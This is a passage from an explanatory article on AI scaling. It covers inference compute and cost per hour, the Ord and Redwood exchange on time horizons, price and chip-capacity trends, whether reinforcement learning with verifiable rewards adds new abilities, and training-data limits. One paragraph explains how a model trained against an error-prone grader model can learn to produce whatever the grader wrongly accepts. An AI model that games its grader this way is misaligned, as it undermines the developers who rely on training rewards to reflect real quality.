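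OpenAI's scores on the same competition allow a rough comparison of the methods. GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, solved 12% of the problems. The o1 model solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring model chose from 1,000 attempts. Most of the improvement came from long reasoning and the training that made it useful. After that, using 64 times the computing added nine percentage points, and another sixteenfold increase added ten.

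In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated attempts helped models fix real software faults. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The software's own tests could identify the repairs that worked. On mathematics problems, Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts more than 95% of the time. However, the methods for choosing among those answers, voting and learned scoring, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, so many correct answers were not selected.

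In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems to test whether inference compute could replace a bigger model. The best method depended on difficulty. The model did best on easier problems by revising one answer repeatedly, and on harder ones by making more separate attempts. Choosing the method to suit the problem gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the computing. On problems that the small model sometimes got right, extra inference could let it beat a model about 14 times larger given the same total computing. On the hardest problems, extra inference achieved little, and a larger model was a better use of computing. The table above suggests why, since no practical number of tries makes up for a chance of success per try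 that is close to zero.

Later evidence makes it hard to say how much of the acceleration after 2024 came from inference compute alone. Epoch AI notes that laboratories increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began producing reasoning tokens within the same few months, so its trend lines can't separate the effects of the three.

### Ord's objection

The trend in METR's time horizons may be a poor guide to what businesses can use if models complete longer tasks only because somebody pays for much more computing per task. In December 2025, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* by the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the trend might show "the Formula 1 of AI performance", which is impressive but impractical. Over the seven years of the trend, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens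 per task. Efficiency improvements had offset part of this growth, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of the best performance was still growing exponentially.

Ord proposed calculating a model's hourly cost by dividing what it costs to have the model attempt a task as long as its time horizon by the number of hours a person would need for that task. METR had published a chart of the time horizon that several models reached at each level of spending. For people, the line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves climb steeply at first and then flatten.

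If a model reaches a horizon of $H(c)$ with a budget of $c$ per task, its hourly cost is $c / H(c)$. This cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. Past that point, each extra hour costs more than the last. Ord also marked a second point, saturation, where lengthening the horizon by 1% requires spending 10% more.

The human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, but beyond those points every model's hourly cost rose. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and where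 the curve flattened.

Ord called this moderate evidence and listed several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and some of them gave their answers only at the last moment, which made their curves jump at the end. The costs of OpenAI's models were suspiciously high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of the older o1. Ord had compared cost with time horizon, without plotting it against release dates or fitting a trend.

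The chart does show that more computing at answer time can't by itself make an old model match a new one. GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 could handle tasks many times longer. With very small token budgets, however, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5, so a model that has learned to reason at length can be a poor choice when it has too few tokens to do so.

### Redwood's reply

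*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that Ord's worry conflates two reasons why models cost more to run. A model may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. Or it may be using more computing to do what a person could do in an hour, and only this makes it less competitive with people.

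The hourly cost rises only if the cost per task grows faster than the length of the tasks. Suppose that task length doubles every three months, making tasks 16 times longer after a year. If the cost per task also doubles every three months, each task costs 16 times as much, but the hourly cost hasn't changed. If the cost per task doubles every two months, each task costs 64 times as much and the hourly cost has quadrupled. Redwood suspected that the first case was closer to what happened in 2025, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the charts in Redwood's reply used invented data to illustrate the argument.

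A second analysis on Redwood Research's blog, from 2026, used METR's actual results. It estimated the cost of each run from its token count and the public price, then divided that by what a person would have cost. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the best recent models typically cost about 3% as much as a person. This ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

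The same analysis also measured the horizon under a spending limit, counting any success as a failure if it cost more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. With limits between a quarter and one thirty-second of human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months after 2024, much as it did without a limit. This is the most direct test of Ord's claim that unsustainable spending partly drives the trend, and the result counts against that claim.

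Ord's method gave such different results because the spending on METR's chart is the maximum allowed on any one task, not the typical cost of a task at the horizon. Expensive successes on very long tasks also raise the horizon, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks. For GPT-5, successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours accounted for most of the rise in the horizon from about two hours to three and a half. Ord's method divides the large budget those tasks need by the much shorter horizon. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it succeeded on a task of one to two hours, but the method requires a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. With Redwood's price estimates, even Ord's method put no model above $59 an hour, about half the human rate.

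The 3% figure still underestimates what a company would pay. It counts only successes, and a model may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for it. Including failures raised the typical cost of o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are also expensive, though costs still showed no general upward trend. The company also has to pay someone to check the work. Suppose each attempt at a two-hour task costs 3% of what an engineer would be paid to do it, half the attempts succeed, and an engineer takes ten minutes to inspect each one. If failures cost the same as successes and retries are independent, the company needs two attempts on average, and spends 6% of the human cost on computing and 17% on inspection. The total of 23% is still far cheaper than having the engineer do the task, but most of it pays for human time, and the saving disappears if each inspection takes an hour.

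Redwood's data are good evidence that the growth in time horizons on METR's software tasks did not depend on letting costs approach human wages. They are much weaker evidence about work that is hard to specify or check, where a model may explore many wrong approaches before anyone notices. The data also use the prices customers pay, which can be lower than a company's full costs.

### How quickly does expensive work become cheap?

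Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that high costs per use can matter in the short run but doubts they will last. Better training lets smaller models match older, larger ones. In distillation, for example, a strong model writes out good reasoning and a cheaper model learns from it.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score,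 by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later were falling by a factor of about 4.7 a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had found a somewhat slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and warned that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had needed more expensive models.

If a model with a new ability cost ten times as much as a person, its price would fall to the human level after about 11 months at Roodman and Bye's average rate, or 17 months if prices fell only fivefold a year. This assumes that long projects get cheaper as quickly as benchmark questions, which nobody has shown. Ord allowed for such a wait, which on these figures would be a year or so between the first demonstration and ordinary use.

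Buyers' own bills have not fallen like this. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected over 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The estimate of the yearly price decline is also uncertain, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year.

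Much of the gap between a halving and a thirteenfold fall probably comes from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can meet an old standard. In practice, many buyers spend the savings on models that use more computing per answer, which is sensible if the better answers are worth the price.

### Is there enough computing to go round?

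Even cheap agents need chips to run. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of chip performance. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) extended that index to include memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

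Memory matters because agents read far more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, and a demanding agent's request as 128,000 read for every 1,000 written. Newer chips are much better at this kind of work, which explains most of the difference between the two growth rates. Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

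Growth of 4.6 times a year means a doubling every five and a half months. Heavy users have been increasing their consumption far faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling at about that monthly rate. If usage doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000 times. One small group can do this for a while by taking a larger share of the available chips, but users as a whole can't.

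The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has also grown faster than computing capacity. Since 2024, METR's time horizon has doubled every 89 days, which is about 17-fold growth a year. If the computing needed per hour of human work stayed constant, a year's 4.6-fold growth in capacity would let agents do 4.6 times as many hours of work, but only about a quarter as many tasks at the new maximum length. To keep the number of maximum-length tasks from falling, the computing per hour of human work would have to fall nearly fourfold a year at those lengths. The analysis on Redwood's blog found that the cost of the longest tasks had not risen relative to human pay, but it doesn't show such a fall in computing. Without that fall, only the highest bidders for chips could run the longest tasks.

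## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The reinforcement learning that teaches models to use extra computing at answer time is mainly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers instead of a person. Supporters of LLMs credit RLVR with much of the progress that products made while base models hardly improved. Critics reply that it only helps a model find answers it could already have produced by chance.

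### How the training works

A laboratory starts with a model and a large collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. The checker gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a widely used formula that scores each answer against its own group:

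$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with a limit on how much any single adjustment counts. The slightly changed model answers a new batch of problems, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

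Every token in an answer gets the same credit. If a right answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the mistake becomes more probable too. This effect mostly averages out over many answers, because useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If only one of the eight answers is right, it scores +2.65. But if all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about an 8% chance of producing a right answer in a group of eight. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand tries, the chance is below 0.1%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the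 base model never generates a correct answer. RLVR can therefore build only on what the model already does occasionally, although training also changes what the model does occasionally.

### Better products from the same base

Kaplan's December 2026 post on pretraining loss included figures that let outsiders compare loss with ability across several OpenAI models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports them. The losses are OpenAI's own, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

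| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ widely in score but hardly at all in loss. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.026 lower, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's losses fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so GPT-4.5's lead in loss equals more than a year's improvement. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

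This is very good evidence that post-training drove progress while base models stood still, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning. Post-training also includes training models to imitate good examples, and o1 and o3 use far more inference compute per question than GPT-4o. Ord estimated that in the first step from ordinary to reasoning models, most of the gain came from longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example, and a smaller part from better reasoning at a given length. The Claude scores fit this, since 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model and accounts for seven of the ten points. But reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning useful, so part of that gain is due to it as well.

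Anyone can download open-weight models, so outsiders can measure their losses directly and run a broader test. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text and code newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was about half as fast (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%).

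All 19 models could already reason at length, so Ivanov's estimate measures only gains made after the original jump from ordinary to reasoning models. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitating stronger models. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss left post-training as the only way to improve them.

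A more speculative clue is when each company's progress sped up. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, whereas many people credit coding agents that help with AI development. The later adoption would explain why each company sped up only once, but Anthropic hasn't published the training details that could settle the question.

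### What the base model can do in 256 tries

None of this shows whether RLVR creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They reasoned that if training had taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still outperform its base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

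The researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR, using six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR-trained models were clearly better. After tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. In the researchers' own training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

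Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 80% but stops the model from using the unusual approach that B needs, so B drops to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 10.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

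Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The team also tested six RLVR algorithms, which all performed about equally well. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems when given enough attempts.

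There is less evidence for the claim that the base model already contained *all* of the trained model's reasoning. The team showed that a base model gave high probability to the trained model's written solutions, but they used only two competition problems. They also limited their finding to current methods and left open whether much longer training could change it.

One kind of training, distillation from DeepSeek's R1, did beat the base model at every number of attempts. But R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on a much bigger base model. The comparison shows that R1 could do things the small model could not, but not whether those abilities came from its size or its training.

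### Longer training and harder problems

A month later, a team led by Mingjie Liu reported the opposite result in a project called ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, which took 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They kept the long run stable by penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference version, resetting that process at intervals and controlling how varied the model's output was. The trained model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

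Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had found, training raised success with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the effect on a programming benchmark. Whether training widens or narrows the range of solvable problems therefore depends on the problems, the training data and how good the base model was.

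Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which an LLM first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely and lets the others fade. At 1,024 attempts, the problems that matter are those the model solves roughly once in a thousand tries. If they need a rare strategy that training happened to favour, the model can now solve more of them. If they need one that faded, it solves fewer. Either can happen without a single new strategy, so ProRL's gains don't prove that reinforcement learning invents anything. (The mathematical model can't rule invention out either, because it assumes that the list never changes.)

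They also looked directly for new strategies by comparing 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. In one programming task, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. But 16 answers are too few to establish that the base model never uses a strategy, because one it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

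Training on problems near the edge of a model's ability seems to matter a great deal. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that hard problems add only modestly to overall scores during training but do the most to expand what a model can solve. It also found that a trained model often stays close enough to its base for a linear approximation to describe the change well, though extended training can gradually move it further away. This would explain why short runs on fairly easy mathematics mostly sharpen existing skills, while ProRL's long run on varied tasks went beyond that.

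### A few words in every hundred

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in an answer the improvement arises. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning raised its success rate on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed on the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the success rate to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

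The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the untrained model begin that way recovered 35% of the gain from training. Most of the rest came from later word choices that simple rules could not reproduce. Inserting "Wait" at set points to prompt the model to check its work did not have the same effect, nor did using the untrained model's most likely word where the two models' choices differed.

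The mixture of the two models also kept more variety. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. So at least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found can be avoided, although this method has to run both models at every token and is not useful as a product.

It is roughly right to say that the untrained model could already do the mathematics in the 96% of tokens it wrote itself. But it could not work out which nudges it needed or when, and Zhang and colleagues could supply this only by consulting the trained model throughout. The nudges also nearly doubled the length of its answers, so some of the gain came from extra inference compute.

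Researchers who study models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to particular behaviour. It found 13 whose connection to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and takes this as evidence that training builds some reasoning behaviour from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns a single kind of representation and the other a small group of features. Those features could also have existed in the base model without playing any part in reasoning.

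### When reliability becomes a new ability

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if it succeeds once in a few hundred tries. This test is reasonable for a single problem but works badly for tasks with many steps.

A base model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts and a twenty-step task about once in a million. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the ten-step task about 35% of the time and the twenty-step task about 12% of the time. It can then do tasks that the base model would almost never complete, even though training taught it no new steps.

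*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RLVR creates new abilities, by perfecting the model's skill at simple sub-tasks it can already solve and joining them into reasoning the base model never produced. On this view, the same training run can sharpen existing skills at the level of sub-tasks and create new abilities at the level of whole problems. For someone deciding whether to keep investing in LLMs, a model that can finish a day's work is valuable whether or not its base model contained every step.

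The objection still applies when a task needs an idea that the model almost never produces. Making other steps more reliable won't supply that idea, and a group of 8 or 16 attempts will almost never contain it. In that case, developers can use a stronger base model, an example from a better model, or a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

### How far more training goes

Even if RLVR does add abilities, it may stop paying off as laboratories spend more on it. Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, ran the first large study of this, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but they found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

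$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computing $C$, $R_0$ is the rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, their best recipe had a $B$ of about 2. At that value, using three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 90% of the possible gain, and using ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 99%.

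The curve can be used for forecasting. Researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, extended it to 100,000, and found that the later results followed it closely. A laboratory can therefore tell fairly early whether a run is worth more money, as it already could with pretraining.

The ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe. In one test, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute, which suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other and that neither can simply replace the other.

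Cheng and colleagues tested such forecasts outside the subject a model had trained on. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which used nearly twice as much computing. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. One model kept improving steadily as computing multiplied, while the other, trained on both mathematics and code, began to level off.

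### Ord's case that it is inefficient

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning was an inefficient use of compute and that its easy gains were nearly over. He started from charts OpenAI had published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

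Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model little from each answer. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in RLVR it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right or wrong. Ord estimated that RLVR provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

Ord wrote that reinforcement learning had still been good value because laboratories had started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, as xAI's charts suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies that cost by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could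 afford. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase to be worthwhile, after which progress would have to come mostly from inference.

The arithmetic about training costs is sound and explains why the early gains cost little. The factor of a million is much less certain. It combines the slope of a chart that had no numbers on its horizontal axis with separate estimates of how inference trades off against pretraining, and it holds only if training methods stay the same. Khatri and colleagues' results, published the same month, show how much those methods can matter.

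Progress since then has not needed anything like a millionfold increase. METR's time horizon roughly quadrupled in the roughly six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Ord may have been right that simply adding reinforcement-learning compute is inefficient, but that was a weak basis for predicting a slowdown, because laboratories could also improve their base models, training problems and algorithms.

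### Work that no program can check

RLVR needs an automatic way to check answers, and most paid work can't be checked that way. No program can reliably decide whether a legal strategy is wise or a report is worth reading. This limit matters little if training on mathematics and code also makes models better at such work. If it doesn't, reinforcement learning could produce models that are superb at programming but only slightly better than before at everything else.

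The evidence on this is limited. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma on many tasks outside mathematics, and that adding programming problems improved programming but did not help on every task. Success in the trained subject did not reliably predict results in others. But their tests of other subjects also had answers that could be scored, so they provide little evidence about judgement or taste. Epoch AI's measures of faster progress have the same weakness. Epoch would like to include more subjects, but few benchmarks cover a long enough series of models.

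Laboratories can replace the checker with a second model that grades answers, perhaps against criteria written by experts. If the grader wrongly accepts one of eight bad answers, the formula at the start of this section gives that answer a score of +2.65, and training makes the model more likely to write others like it. An occasional grading mistake does little harm when the grader judges a finished product once, but over thousands of training steps the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

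## Was the supply of training data running out?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so a laboratory can make as much training material as it can check. Pretraining depends mostly on text that people have already written. If the model and its training text grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, every fourfold increase in computing requires twice as much text. By the end of 2024, an early champion of scaling thought the supply of text was nearly exhausted.

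### One internet

Ilya Sutskever argued that training data was running out in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) quotes his prediction that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said that computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". He still thought existing data could take AI further, according to a press account that Low (2024) reposted. He also said that progress could come from models generating new data or comparing several answers before settling on one.

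*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing spent on pretraining grows fourfold. With that growth in computing, laboratories would want twice as much text each year as the year before.

A year before the talk, the Skeptic in Patel's debate had put the worry more strongly. The Skeptic estimated from rough scaling curves that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take $10^{35}$ operations and 100,000 times as much text as the world had. Better algorithms, repeated passes over the data and training on images might each help once, the Skeptic argued, but none would provide exponential growth. For the opposing view, Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed that data "will not be a blocker" but declined to explain why.

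The Skeptic was right that one-off gains can't make up a factor of 100,000, but the estimate of $10^{35}$ for training compute now looks much too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a billionth as much computing to train, and the best models of early 2026 could already finish software tasks that take a person many hours.

### Counting the web

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they later revised with figures for 2024. They took the size of Google's index as a guide to the number of public web pages, and measured the average length of a page in Common Crawl, a huge free archive of the web. Their central values give

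$$\frac{250 \text{ billion pages} \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes per page}}{4 \text{ bytes per token}} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from not knowing how many pages there are.

They then judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text without making a model worse, because much of it is junk. But a model can train on good text more than once, which they counted as multiplying the supply by three to five. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

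The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Growing another 40-fold at that rate takes a little over four years, which leads to 2028, the team's median date. Their range runs from 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers keep training small models on extra text. (An earlier version of the estimate had sounded more urgent. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, cite it as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.)

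Because projected demand grows so fast, even large errors in the estimated stock of data barely change the projected date. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months. The date depends more on the assumption that demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, which may have been too high, since most leading laboratories barely increased their training compute in the two and a half years after GPT-4. The period in which data was projected to run out has now begun, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than before, so a shortage has not stopped progress there.

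The estimate covers only public text written by people. Social networks and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens, but using private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and the text is split among rival companies. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also thought existing images and video, if counted as tokens, were too few to prevent a shortage, though LeCun has argued that vision carries far more information than text. Despite their paper's title, they expected developers to overcome the shortage, most likely with model-generated text, data from other fields and more efficient learning.

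### Reading the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch a fixed supply is to go over it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what a repeated token is worth. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted the formula

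$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes after the first, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would have worked as well. The constant $R^*$, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, came out at about 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes about 10.5 times, but no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times. Adding computer code helped too. Mixing in Python gave the effect of twice as many tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

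In practice the limit can arrive sooner, because the formula leaves out memorisation. After enough passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues studied this problem using only 200 million tokens but unlimited computing. With the usual settings, both extra passes and bigger models eventually raised the loss. They fixed this with weight decay, which pushes the parameters towards zero, at up to 30 times its normal strength. Then they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions.

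The best system they trained, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raised the estimate to 5.17 times. A laboratory would not have to run a whole ensemble for its customers, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

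This makes sense for someone who has more computing power than text, but it uses a lot of that power. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, 200 million tokens call for a 10-million-parameter model. The five models together have 700 times as many parameters, and each went over the text many times. If laboratories want twice as much text every year, a 3.75-fold gain covers only about two years. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as in this experiment. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging but still far less text than a full-sized run uses.

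### Filtering and rewriting

Developers can also improve the text they have by rewriting it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens of different kinds of text and averaged their scores on 12 tests. To produce the rewritten text, they used a small model to convert web pages rated highly for educational value into another format, then mixed the results half and half with original pages.

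| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with a low educational rating | 8.8 |
| Web pages with a high educational rating | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best web collection tested | 13.8 |
| Half original pages, half rewritten like Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half original pages, half rewritten as questions and answers in an FAQ | 14.5 |
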